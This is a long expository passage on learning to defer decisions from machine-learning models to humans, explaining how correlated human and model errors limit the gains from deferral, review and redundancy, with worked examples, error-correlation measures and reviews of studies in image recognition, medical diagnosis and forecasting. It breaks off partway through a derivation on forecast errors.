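# Learning when to defer to humans whose errors correlate with the model's

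## Deferring decisions from a model to a human

Deferral means letting a human decide an item in place of a machine-learning model. An item can be any case where the decision can be right or wrong, such as a chest X-ray, a suspicious bank transfer or a forum post that may break the rules. Usually the model decides most items alone and people decide the rest. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of content moderation at Facebook and other platforms, where an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and a team of moderators screens the others.

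People often have information that the model never receives. This is a better reason to defer some decisions to them than saving human time, since leaving every decision to the model would save more. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who has looked after the same patient for years, working alongside a medical system that draws on millions of publications and health records. With such information, the human is right on some items where the model is wrong, and deferral improves the answers only on those items. If the model is already right, deferring either changes nothing or makes the answer wrong, and if both are wrong, it takes up the human's time without correcting the error.

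It matters which items the human gets wrong, as well as how many. A radiologist who misses one tumour in ten helps a lot if the software misses different tumours, but hardly at all if it misses the same ones. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) make this argument about doctors and large language models, saying that a second opinion removes errors only to the extent that its own errors fall on different cases. They add that health systems often deploy these models on the assumption that a second automated check can only help.

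### Three roles for the human

What a shared error does to the outcome depends partly on the job the human has.

In deferral proper, the human acts as a substitute and answers instead of the model. *AI, Meet Human*, a survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), describes an orchestrator that assigns each item to either the model or the human, who then work independently of each other. A moderator in this role reviews the posts that the model defers, without seeing a verdict from the model. Radiology departments could also divide cases this way. *Reimagining AI in Radiology*, published in Applied Radiology, describes a plan in which software may handle routine cases alone while ambiguous or critical ones go to a radiologist. Because the final answer always comes from either the model or the human, no assignment can produce a correct answer for an item that both would get wrong.

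In assistance, a human decides every item after seeing some of the model's output. For example, a judge may read a computed risk score before a bail decision, or a radiologist may study a scan alongside the software's findings. Nalisnick and colleagues call assistance by far the most popular way of pairing people with models. As Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, human and model can also arrive at an answer that neither had at the start, so assistance can in principle produce a correct answer where both would have been wrong separately. It can also lead to over-reliance, in which a human who would have been right alone accepts a wrong answer from the model.

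When the human serves as a second check, they receive a finished answer and accept or reject it. In Punzi and colleagues' example, a forum moderator sees a message together with the model's prediction, such as that it is hate speech, and agrees or disagrees. Physicians do the same when they review a message to a patient that a model has drafted. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) uses this task to compare human reviewers with automated ones. The doctor and the model can also switch roles, with the model reading second.

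Review and assistance overlap because the human sees the model's output in both. In practice, the model's answer takes effect under review unless the reviewer intervenes, whereas under assistance no decision is made until the human acts.

(Nalisnick and colleagues list one more arrangement, combination, in which a formula merges the two answers. One project identified supernovae by pooling the classifications of volunteers with those of a neural network. The human there casts a vote and holds none of the three roles.)

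### From the reject option to learning to defer

Deferral grew out of the reject option, which lets a classifier withhold its answer. C. K. Chow analysed this option in a 1970 paper, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Under Chow's rule, the machine declines to answer whenever the probability that its best guess is correct falls below a threshold. The pattern then goes to exceptional handling, such as a rescan or manual inspection. Rejecting patterns prevents some errors but also withholds some correct answers. Chow assigned the same penalty to every reject, so the rule doesn't account for the accuracy of the person who does the inspecting.

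*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for a model to abstain. An item may be ambiguous, because it lies where the classes overlap or where the model has not captured the true pattern, or it may be too unlike anything in the training data. The distinction matters when rejected items go to a person. A radiologist may well struggle with a blurred scan too, but a scan from a new make of machine may look ordinary to a person even though it is unfamiliar to the model.

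*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) takes the human's own errors into account and calls this approach learning to defer. Its example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on a form of the disease without pigment. A reject option would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, it may be better to keep the model's uncertain answer and give the doctor other cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, 2023) similarly explains that when the human is just as inaccurate as the uncertain model, it may help to defer items on which the model is less uncertain but the human is more accurate. The reject option is a special case of learning to defer in which the human does equally well on every item.

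Later work kept this framing. Mozannar and Sontag gave a training method with firmer theoretical backing. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which deals with language models and overbooked experts, still introduces the field through their paper and the one by Madras and colleagues. In the melanoma example, however, the model and the doctor are weak on the same cases, and the remedy works only because somebody knows this. If nobody had noticed the doctor's trouble with unpigmented melanoma, those cases would still have gone to the doctor.

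### Routers, confidence and complementarity

The router, also called the "rejector" or "orchestrator", is the rule that decides whose answer to use for each item. It works like a triage nurse, who sends one patient to a surgeon and another to the pharmacy but treats neither.

Most simple routers use confidence, a number that estimates how likely an answer is to be right. For example, a spam filter might label an email as spam with a confidence of 0.97. People tend to express their confidence in phrases like "fairly sure", and Nalisnick and colleagues note that people are typically not good at giving accurate numbers for it.

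A confidence score can be good in two ways that are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. A student who leaves an exam knowing exactly which questions they got wrong has excellent discrimination.

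Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, or vice versa. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a system that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.6. The score is perfectly calibrated, but a router can't use it to choose which answers to defer because they all have the same score. Conversely, a student who claims to be 99% sure of every right answer and 95% sure of every wrong one is far too confident about the wrong ones, but a router with a threshold of 97% would separate the two groups without error.

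Calibration also depends on how items are grouped, and Nalisnick and colleagues define it relative to a particular grouping. A forecaster's figures can be right over the whole year but much too low every April and much too high every October. Similarly, a model can be well calibrated overall but overconfident about one rare kind of item. If the human is also confident and wrong about that kind of item, the two share a blind spot that a router relying on confidence will not detect.

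Complementarity means that a human and a model perform better together than either does alone. Two friends at a pub quiz achieve it if one knows football and the other knows opera, but probably not if both know football. Ferrario and colleagues, who define complementarity by comparing errors on a set of items with known answers, are wary of treating it as a gold standard. A team can meet the definition and still perform badly if each member performs worse alone, and complementarity can be measured only once the correct answers are known. It also doesn't account for the size of the gain or the human effort required.

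### A thousand items

Suppose a model and a human answer the same 1,000 items without seeing each other's answers. Judged against the reference labels, which count as correct but may contain mistakes, the model is wrong on 100 items and the human on 200.

The human can still be well worth consulting despite being wrong twice as often as the model. This depends on how many of the model's 100 errors are also among the human's 200.

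In the first case, errors are independent, so the human is as likely to be wrong on items the model gets right as on items it gets wrong. The human is wrong on 20% of all items, and therefore on 20% of the model's 100 errors, which gives 20 joint errors (items both get wrong). Subtracting from the totals gives the other three cells.

| | Human right | Human wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 720 (both right) | 180 (only the model right) | 900 |
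| **Model wrong** | 80 (only the human right) | 20 (both wrong) | 100 |
| **Total** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The 80 items that only the human gets right are the opportunity (Ω, here 8% of all items), the most that deferral could gain. The 180 that only the model gets right are the override risk (R, here 18%), because deferring on one of them turns a right answer into a wrong one. A router that sent every item to the human would gain the 80 and lose the 180, for 800 right answers against the model's 900. A hypothetical oracle router, which picks a correct answer whenever either party has one, would get 980 right. Real routers get fewer right, some of them far fewer.

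Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals fill in the same four cells before adopting a model, but with the labels reversed. They call items that only the model gets right "rescue potential" and items that only the clinician gets right "substitution risk", because in their setting the model is added to catch what the clinician misses. Whether a cell counts as a danger or a benefit depends on which of the two is meant to check the other.

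If the model is still wrong on 100 items and the human on 200, but both are now wrong on 70 items, the error correlation, φ, rises from 0 under independence to about 0.42. Both are right on 770 items, only the model on 130, and only the human on 30. The oracle router's score falls from 980 to 930. A human who took over all 100 of the model's mistakes would correct 30 of them, compared with 80 under independence, and the other 70 would become the human's mistakes.

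Testing the model and the human separately would not reveal any of this, because their individual scores would be the same with any number of joint errors from 0 to 100.

The figure of 70 shared errors is invented and high, three and a half times the 20 that independence predicts. Amoei and colleagues work through a milder hypothetical audit, also of 1,000 cases, in which doctor and model share 15 errors where independence predicts about 7. Anyone who uses a human to back up a model has to ask how to detect such an excess of shared errors, how much a router can still gain despite it, and how much confidence a reviewer's approval then justifies.

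## What correlated error is and how it is measured

Errors are correlated when a mistake by one party changes the odds that the other has made a mistake on the same item. The two don't have to give the same wrong answer or go wrong for the same reason.

### From two error rates to a joint one

The human's error rate, e_H, is the share of items the human gets wrong, and the model's error rate, e_A, is the share the model gets wrong. For each item, X is 1 if the human is wrong and 0 otherwise, and Y is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 otherwise. Over all items, X averages e_H and Y averages e_A. The product XY is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the joint error rate.

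The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here that comes to P(both wrong) − e_H·e_A. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call it the excess joint error, because e_H·e_A is the joint error rate that independence predicts. To get a correlation, divide the covariance by the two standard deviations. A variable that takes only the values 0 and 1 and averages e has a standard deviation of √(e(1−e)), so

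φ = (P(both wrong) − e_H·e_A) / √(e_H(1−e_H)·e_A(1−e_A))

and, rearranged,

P(both wrong) = e_H·e_A + φ·√(e_H(1−e_H)·e_A(1−e_A)).

In the example of the thousand items, e_H is 0.2 and e_A is 0.1. The product is 0.02 and the square root is 0.12, so the joint error rate is 0.02 + 0.12φ. Per thousand items, this gives:

| φ | Both wrong | Only the human right (Ω) | Only the model right (R) | Human's accuracy on the model's errors | Human's accuracy on the model's right answers |
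|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 180 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 68 | 32 | 132 | 32% | 85% |
| 2/3 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 89% |

The human is right on 800 items in every row. As φ rises, more of these are items the model also gets right, where the human's answer adds nothing. The middle row is realistic, since Shi and colleagues measured a φ of 0.41 between panels of human raters and language models.

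In this example, the maximum φ is 2/3 rather than 1, because the human and the model can't share more than the model's 100 errors. When the model is more accurate than the human, the maximum is √(e_A(1−e_H) / (e_H(1−e_A))), and at that value the human corrects none of the model's errors. A φ of 0.4 is 60% of the maximum here, so the human corrects 60% fewer of the model's errors than if their errors were independent.

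### The most a router can gain

Shi and colleagues write the accuracy of any router as the model's accuracy, plus the share of items that the router defers and only the human gets right, minus the share that the router defers and only the model gets right. A router is therefore more accurate than the model alone only if it defers more of the items that only the human gets right (Ω) than of those that only the model gets right (R).

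An oracle router defers everything in Ω and nothing in R. The human alone gets R wrong and the model alone gets Ω wrong, so the oracle beats the human by R and the model by Ω. Its gain over the better of the two is therefore the smaller of these amounts, min{Ω, R}.

In the example the model is more accurate than the human, so the oracle gains Ω, which is 8 percentage points under independence, 3.2 at φ = 0.4 and zero at φ = 2/3. At φ = 2/3 the human and the model still disagree on 100 items, but the model is right on all of them, so frequent disagreement doesn't prove that the human can correct any of the model's errors.

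Ω is the share of items that the human gets right and the model gets wrong, and R is the share that the model gets right and the human gets wrong. R minus Ω always equals the human's error rate minus the model's (e_H − e_A), whatever the correlation, so if those error rates are fixed, each extra item that both get wrong reduces Ω and R by one item each. If the human and the model are equally accurate, Ω and R are equal. If each is right 90% of the time, an oracle router, which picks whichever one is right on each item, could reach 99% accuracy if their errors are independent, but only 90% if they err on the same items.

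### Measures that are easy to confuse

Researchers who compare two sets of errors rarely report φ. They use several other measures, and the differences matter for deferral.

Raw agreement is the share of items on which both parties are right or both are wrong. In the example, it is 74% under independence and 83.6% at φ = 0.4. Agreement depends heavily on accuracy. Two parties that are each right 95% of the time and err independently agree on 90.5% of items (0.95² + 0.05²), more than the correlated pair in the example.

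Error consistency corrects for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to find out whether image-recognition networks and people use the same strategy, reasoning that two systems with the same strategy should find the same pictures hard. They take the observed agreement, c_obs, and compare it with the agreement that two independent parties of the same accuracy would reach by chance, c_exp = (1−e_H)(1−e_A) + e_H·e_A. Then

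κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

This is Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between raters, but Geirhos and colleagues apply it to whether each answer is right rather than to the answers themselves. Zero means the errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and 1 means the two always fail together. In the example c_exp is 0.74, so φ = 0.4 corresponds to κ = 0.096/0.26, or about 0.37. The two numbers are close because the numerator of κ is always twice the excess joint error. When both parties are equally accurate, κ and φ are identical.

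Like φ, κ has a ceiling below 1 when accuracies differ (0.62 in the example). Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that many published comparisons of people with networks overlook this, and that κ is zero whenever exactly one party makes no errors, however bad the other is. They also prove that, for parties of equal accuracy, κ is the share of items on which one party would have to copy the other's result, performing independently on the rest, to produce the same overlap. A κ of 0.4 thus means as much overlap as copying two results in five would produce, even if nobody copied anything.

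Klein and colleagues recommend choosing test items on which the humans are right exactly half the time, because κ then equals the copying share regardless of the model's accuracy. This works for a laboratory comparison, but a hospital that wants to know how often its doctors and software are both wrong about its own patients can't choose the patients that way.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), a paper on language models that grade or train other language models, raises two objections to error consistency. The measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how sure each party was. For example, a model that gives two options 49% and 51% is nearly the same as one that gives them 51% and 49%, but their top answers are different.

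The proposed replacement is CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which keeps the formula for κ but computes c_obs and c_exp from the probabilities each party gives to the answer options. c_obs becomes the average chance that the two parties' answers match if each party draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. For one item, this chance is the sum, over all options, of the first party's probability times the second's. c_exp is the agreement expected if the parties were independent and each gave the right option its average probability across items, with the rest spread evenly over the wrong options.

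Goel and colleagues illustrate the difference between error consistency and CAPA with two models answering two questions, each with two options. Both models give option A the higher probability on both questions, but A is correct on only one. Their error consistency is the maximum of 1. Their CAPA is only 0.21, because one model gives A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. A low CAPA can therefore reflect uncertainty as well as different errors, and even two copies of the same model score below 1 if their predictions are uncertain.

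*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two parties give the same wrong answer on the items they both get wrong. The rate expected by chance depends on the number of options. On the first set of questions, which had three wrong options each, random guessers would match a third of the time, while pairs of language models matched about 60% of the time. On a second set, most of which had ten options, random guessers would match 12.7% of the time. The measure doesn't account for how often both parties are wrong. Two parties that are both wrong on only one item in a thousand, and give the same wrong answer to it, score 100%. Any pair also scores 100% on yes/no questions, because each question has only one wrong answer.

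### Two hard examples

In the running example, φ is 0.4 and the human and the model are both wrong on 68 items. If the items are exam questions with four options, the two could choose the same wrong option all 68 times or different wrong options every time. φ and error consistency are the same in both cases, but agreement when both are wrong falls from 100% in the first case to 0% in the second, and CAPA falls from 0.40 to 0.15 if every answer is treated as certain.

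Whether two wrong answers match makes no difference to a router, but it matters a lot for a second check, because different answers show that at least one is wrong. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions a Swedish railway system that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. The trains stop if both programs fail in different ways, but keep moving if both produce the same wrong result.

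Now suppose the items are yes/no questions, and the human and the model are each 90% sure of all their answers except on the 68 joint errors. In one version, both are 55% sure of their answers on those items, and in the other, both are 95% sure. In both versions, φ is still 0.4 and agreement given that both are wrong is 100%. But someone could use low confidence to flag all 68 items for a specialist or a further test in the first version, and none of them in the second.

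CAPA does rise here, from 0.04 to 0.20, but it can mislead because it averages confidence over all the items. A pair in which both are 55% sure on their shared errors and completely certain on everything else has a CAPA of 0.08. A pair in which both are 95% sure on their shared errors and 60% sure on everything else has a lower CAPA, 0.07, even though this is the pair with the shared blind spot.

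A more direct measure is the rate of confident joint error, which is the share of all items on which both parties are wrong and each reports confidence at or above a threshold fixed in advance. With a threshold of 90%, this rate is zero in the hesitant version and 6.8% in the confident one. It should be compared with the product of the two parties' separate rates of confident error, which is the rate expected if those errors were independent. If the human is confidently wrong on 5% of items and the model on 3%, the expected rate is 1.5 per thousand items.

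| Measure | Same wrong option | Different wrong options | Both hesitant on shared errors | Both confident on shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 83.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| φ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Error consistency | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| CAPA | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Agreement given both wrong | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Confident joint error | n/a | n/a | 0% | 6.8% |

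Measuring the rate of confident joint error requires asking the humans how sure they are. CAPA requires even more from them, a probability for every option. Shi and colleagues used a five-point scale from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", which is enough to set a threshold.

An analysis of deferral should start from φ or the excess joint error, because either one, together with the two error rates, determines Ω and R. It should also include the rate of confident joint error, which covers the shared errors that a confidence-based router will miss.

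### Independent on each item, correlated overall

None of these measures explains why errors overlap. One cause is that some items are harder than others, which can produce overlap even without copying, common training or contact between the parties.

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), written for NASA, models correlated error in redundant software. Engineers at the time hoped to make critical software, such as flight control, more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by vote. The paper considers the whole population of programmers who might write such a program and assigns each input x a number θ(x), the share of that population whose programs would fail on it.

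Pick two programmers at random. On a given input, the chance that both of their programs fail is θ(x) times θ(x), exactly as independence requires. The overall rate of joint failure is the average of θ² across inputs, and

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on an input would be the square of their average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs, which is positive unless almost every input is equally hard. Programs written in complete isolation will therefore still fail together more often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. The two conditions are equally likely, and the same one applies to both coins on each toss. Each coin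 lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails on 26% of tosses instead of the 25% expected under independence.

What is hard for a person may be easy for a model, so a human and a model need two difficulty functions, θ_H and θ_A. If their errors are independent on each single item, then

P(both wrong) = e_H·e_A + covariance of θ_H and θ_A.

The covariance is negative if the human tends to do well on items that are hard for the model, which would make the human the ideal partner. Littlewood and Miller (1989) sought the same effect in software by having teams use deliberately different methods, and showed that different development choices make different behaviour likely.

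The effect can be large. Suppose that 800 of the thousand items are easy and 200 are hard, and that errors are independent within each group.

| | Items | Model wrong | Human wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 80 (10%) | 2 (0.25%) |
| Hard | 200 | 80 (40%) | 120 (60%) | 48 (24%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 50 |

φ is zero among the easy items and zero among the hard ones, but 0.25 for all of them together. It follows that φ describes two parties on a particular mix of items. An evaluation that leaves out the hard cases can report independent errors for a human and a model that fail together regularly once they are at work.

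Eckhardt and Lee doubted for a similar reason that any single correlation coefficient could capture the problem, since the chance of a shared failure varies from one input to the next. They also showed that majority voting makes errors more likely on inputs where θ is above one half. If 60% of programmers would get an input wrong, a majority vote of three programs gets it wrong 65% of the time, and larger votes are wrong even more often. Adding reviewers from the same population therefore helps only on items that most of them get right, and makes the majority more likely to be wrong on items that most of them get wrong.

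To show the scale of the effect, they assumed a plausible spread of difficulty for programs that fail once in 5,000 runs on average. If the programs failed independently, a vote of five would fail less than once in a billion runs. With the varying difficulty, a vote needs seventeen programs to be that reliable.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Those figures rested on an assumed spread of difficulty. Knight and Leveson put independence to a direct test in an experiment published in 1986.

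Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to write a program that read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, using a different set for each so that a common test wouldn't filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

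Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 such inputs, a tenth of the actual number. A statistical test of independence gave a score of 100.51, when any score above 2.33 was enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

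Some pairs were much worse than the average. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of those and 613 others, so replacing the Virginia program's answers with the California program's would not have corrected any of its failures. Their φ is about 0.59, the maximum possible for two programs with those failure rates.

Knowing that two parties share a misconception is not enough to predict how many errors they will share. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. This misunderstanding caused between 71 and 206 failures per program, but it made more than one program fail on only eight inputs. Other programmers forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This made one of their programs fail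 on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that programmers may make many of the same mistakes, or that shared mistakes are the most likely to remain after debugging. If debugging leaves shared mistakes behind, it improves each program but makes the programs' remaining mistakes more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off.

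The experiment covered one task, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience outside their degrees. According to the paper, the result may not extend to other programs, and voting may still be worthwhile. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, likewise finds clear evidence for some gain in reliability, but no agreement on how much. An experiment with 27 programming students also can't show how much a doctor's errors overlap with a language model's. It does show that a lack of contact between the people involved in two checks doesn't guarantee that the checks fail independently.

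### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

That inference is still in use. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) responds to a study by Zhou and colleagues, who judged current AI models unsafe for laboratories partly because they failed to pass 70% accuracy at spotting hazards. Radpour replies that an imperfect model can still make a laboratory safer as a second pair of eyes, and gives a table of the expected gains. In one row, the human catches 80% of hazards, the AI catches 70%, and only 6% get past both. The argument has four premises:

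1. The human misses 20% of hazards.
2. The AI misses 30% of hazards.
3. The AI misses 30% of the hazards that the human misses, the same share as of all the others.
4. Somebody acts on every hazard that either of them catches.

It follows that 30% of 20%, or 6%, of hazards get through.

Premises 1 and 2 are measurements a laboratory could make. Premise 4 depends on whether people heed the AI's warnings, as Radpour acknowledges. Premise 3, independence, is the one that fails. Radpour requires the errors to be "weakly correlated" and names correlated errors as the most dangerous case, but multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the errors are uncorrelated, and Radpour doesn't measure the correlation.

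It defends the premise by pointing out that a language model doesn't get tired, develop tunnel vision in an emergency or grow used to bad practice. This is a good reason to expect little overlap in errors caused by tiredness, but it doesn't apply to hazards that both a rested person and a model find hard to notice. Eckhardt and Lee showed that variation in difficulty between items is enough to correlate two parties' errors, even if the only weakness they share is finding the same items hard.

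For these miss rates, the formula gives the share of hazards that both the human and the AI miss as 0.06 + 0.183φ. At φ = 0.1, both miss 7.8% of hazards. At φ = 0.4, both miss 13.3%, more than twice the figure in Radpour's table, and the gain from adding the AI shrinks from 14 percentage points to less than 7. At the maximum φ, about 0.76, the AI misses every hazard that the human misses, so 20% go undetected, the same as before the laboratory installed the AI.

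Radpour's broader point still holds, since cutting missed hazards from 20% to 13.3% is a substantial improvement, and we can't tell from a model's score alone whether it is safe to use alongside people. But the two accuracy figures, 80% and 70%, are compatible with any joint miss rate from 0% to 20%. Finding where a real laboratory falls in that range requires showing the same hazards to the person and the AI separately and counting those that both miss.

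## How far human and model errors overlap before they interact

Researchers have measured this overlap for pictures, medical cases and forecasts, with the person and the model answering separately. In most of these studies, the errors overlap more than they would if they were independent, but far from completely.

### Why separate answers go wrong together

Humans and models can make the same errors because some items are hard for anyone, which is the cause Eckhardt and Lee analysed. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares the two on 160 puzzles that asked for the most likely explanation of something. People solved 78.8% of them on average. They were right 82.5% of the time on puzzles that the language model DeepSeek-R1 also solved, but only 47.8% of the time on those it failed, slightly worse than guessing. Human accuracy was similar,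 at 48.7%, on puzzles that at least three-quarters of the tested models failed. Puzzle length doesn't explain this, because the correlation between the models' and people's accuracy on each puzzle was still 0.67 after adjusting for length.

Models can also learn common human mistakes, because language models train on text that people wrote and image classifiers usually train on labels that people assigned. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models repeat race-based medicine, which treats patients differently because of supposed biological differences between races. A doctor who learned the same false belief in training won't notice the error. Doctor and model may both answer confidently, even when the question isn't difficult, so learned mistakes like this one are a likely source of shared blind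 spots. The paper leaves open whether combining doctors with models reduces such biases or amplifies them.

People and models can also rely on the same sources or cues. A false news report will mislead any human or model forecaster that trusts it. The wording of a question can also mislead both. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people and language models filled in blanks in short problems about everyday situations, and changing a single word could make both more or less accurate. In one problem, both tend to miss the correct answer, which is that the soup gets "colder". The people's errors were broadly consistent when they saw a problem again, so they were not simply guessing or inattentive.

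It is hard to tell from the errors alone which cause produced them. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that shape and texture often go together in pictures. A network that relies on texture can therefore give the same answers as a person who relies on shape, until the two cues conflict.

### Pictures

The longest record of measurements comes from image recognition, the field for which Geirhos and colleagues designed error consistency (κ). Early results were encouraging for pairing people with networks. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021), Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers cited the work of Geirhos and colleagues as evidence that people and networks make different types of error. They combined a person's label with a network's probabilities using a formula that assumes conditional independence,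 meaning that once you know what a picture shows, the person's answer gives no further information about the network's.

The assumption was roughly right for the two sets of pictures tested, where the remaining dependence was weak. On the harder set, noisy pictures in 16 categories, people were wrong 9.99% of the time and the network 11.1%, but combining their answers reduced the error rate to 6.62%. For one picture of a bear, the person answered "dog" and the network gave "bear" a calibrated probability of 78%. The formula combined these and gave "bear" a probability of 74%.

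Later measurements show a moderate overlap. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced a set of distorted images for testing models trained on vast numbers of web images, and found κ of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models.

The overlap between two people's errors is a baseline for judging the overlap between a person's and a model's. Xu and colleagues reanalysed a public collection of answers to pictures with 65 kinds and levels of distortion, such as blur, noise and low contrast, and sorted the distortions by how much they reduced human accuracy. Almost all the models overlapped less with people than people did with each other, so one person's error on a picture was better evidence that another person would get it wrong than that one of these models would.

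The overlap also changed with the severity of the distortion. When the distortion was mild, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often gave the same wrong label. Xu and colleagues suggest that a slightly degraded picture can contain a "false lead" towards one particular wrong answer, and some of these leads misled the models too. When the distortion was severe, people's errors differed more from one another, and the overlap between their errors and those of convolutional networks, a common type of neural network, fell almost to zero for blurred and noisy pictures.

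The models in that analysis were specialised image models such as ResNet and CLIP. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including 23 commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model named the objects in 80 black silhouettes, choosing from 16 options, and the study compared its answers with the published answers of ten people. κ between pairs of those people averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people. Four of those 34 overlapped with people at least as much as people overlapped with each other, and the best of the four was Claude Opus 4.6. The median for the other 30 was 78% of the human level, or a κ of about 0.38.

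Even that much overlap makes deferral less useful. The ten people averaged about 72% accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the silhouettes and has a κ of 0.38 with these people. A typical person would then correct about 37% of the model's errors, compared with 72% if the errors were independent. However, silhouettes may exaggerate the overlap because they contain no colour or texture, which leaves both models and people with little to go on except the outline.

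### Medical cases

Zöller and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with 2,133 written case descriptions from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors submit and solve cases. Physicians, most of them still in training, had entered 40,762 diagnoses, often as a ranked list of possibilities. The researchers gave the same descriptions to five language models and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. The doctors who submitted each case and a panel of editors settled the correct answer before anyone else attempted it.

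The models' lists omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed, most often in first place. So physicians could correct a substantial share of the models' errors, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Zöller and colleagues conclude that people and models make different kinds of errors.

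The errors were still far from independent. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, so if the errors were independent, they would also have listed it in 51% of the cases that a model missed. The published percentages imply a φ of about 0.3 for both the model that missed the fewest cases and the one that missed the most.

Pooling the lists of five physicians reduced missed diagnoses to only 22% of cases, and the pooled list included the correct diagnosis in 55% to 65% of the cases that a model missed. But φ rose slightly, to between 0.3 and 0.4. We would expect this from Eckhardt and Lee's analysis of difficulty, because pooling removes mistakes that one physician makes and the others don't. This leaves the cases that most physicians find hard, and the models tend to miss those too. When the group missed a diagnosis, a model listed it only 17% to 32% of the time.

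When a physician and a model were both wrong, they also put the same wrong diagnosis first less often than two models did. The study's medical vocabulary has more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers can differ widely. These differences help when a formula pools the answers, because support for wrong diagnoses is spread out while support for the correct one adds up. Adding one physician's list improved every model's results. The differences wouldn't help a router, which only chooses between the physician and the model, because both are wrong in these cases.

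The gains may be smaller in practice. The platform's editors choose cases partly for their educational value, which probably leaves out many of the routine cases doctors see, and Zöller and colleagues regard their improvements as an upper bound. All five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, also date from 2023 or early 2024. Today's models would miss fewer of these cases, and we can't tell from the study what share of the remaining misses a physician would correct.

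### Forecasts

The highest figure for human-model overlap, a correlation of 0.963 between expert and model errors, comes from forecasting. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared experts' probabilities with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 181 questions about future events from ForecastBench. In the same paper, the correlation was only 0.216 on 43 social-science survey experiments, for which people and a smaller version of GPT-5 had predicted the size of each effect.

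Byun and Wilder calculate these correlations from the size and direction of each error, meaning the difference between the forecast and what happened. The correlations are not values of φ, because a forecast of 40% isn't simply right or wrong. If an event occurs after one forecaster gave it a 40% chance and another gave it 10%, both erred in the same direction, but a router would still gain by choosing the first.

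A bigger problem is that chance affects both errors equally. Suppose an event has a true probability of q. The human's forecast is q + a and the model's is q + b, where a and b are their misjudgements. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two errors are then

(q + a) − Y = (q − Y) + a

(q + b) − Y = (q − Y) + b.

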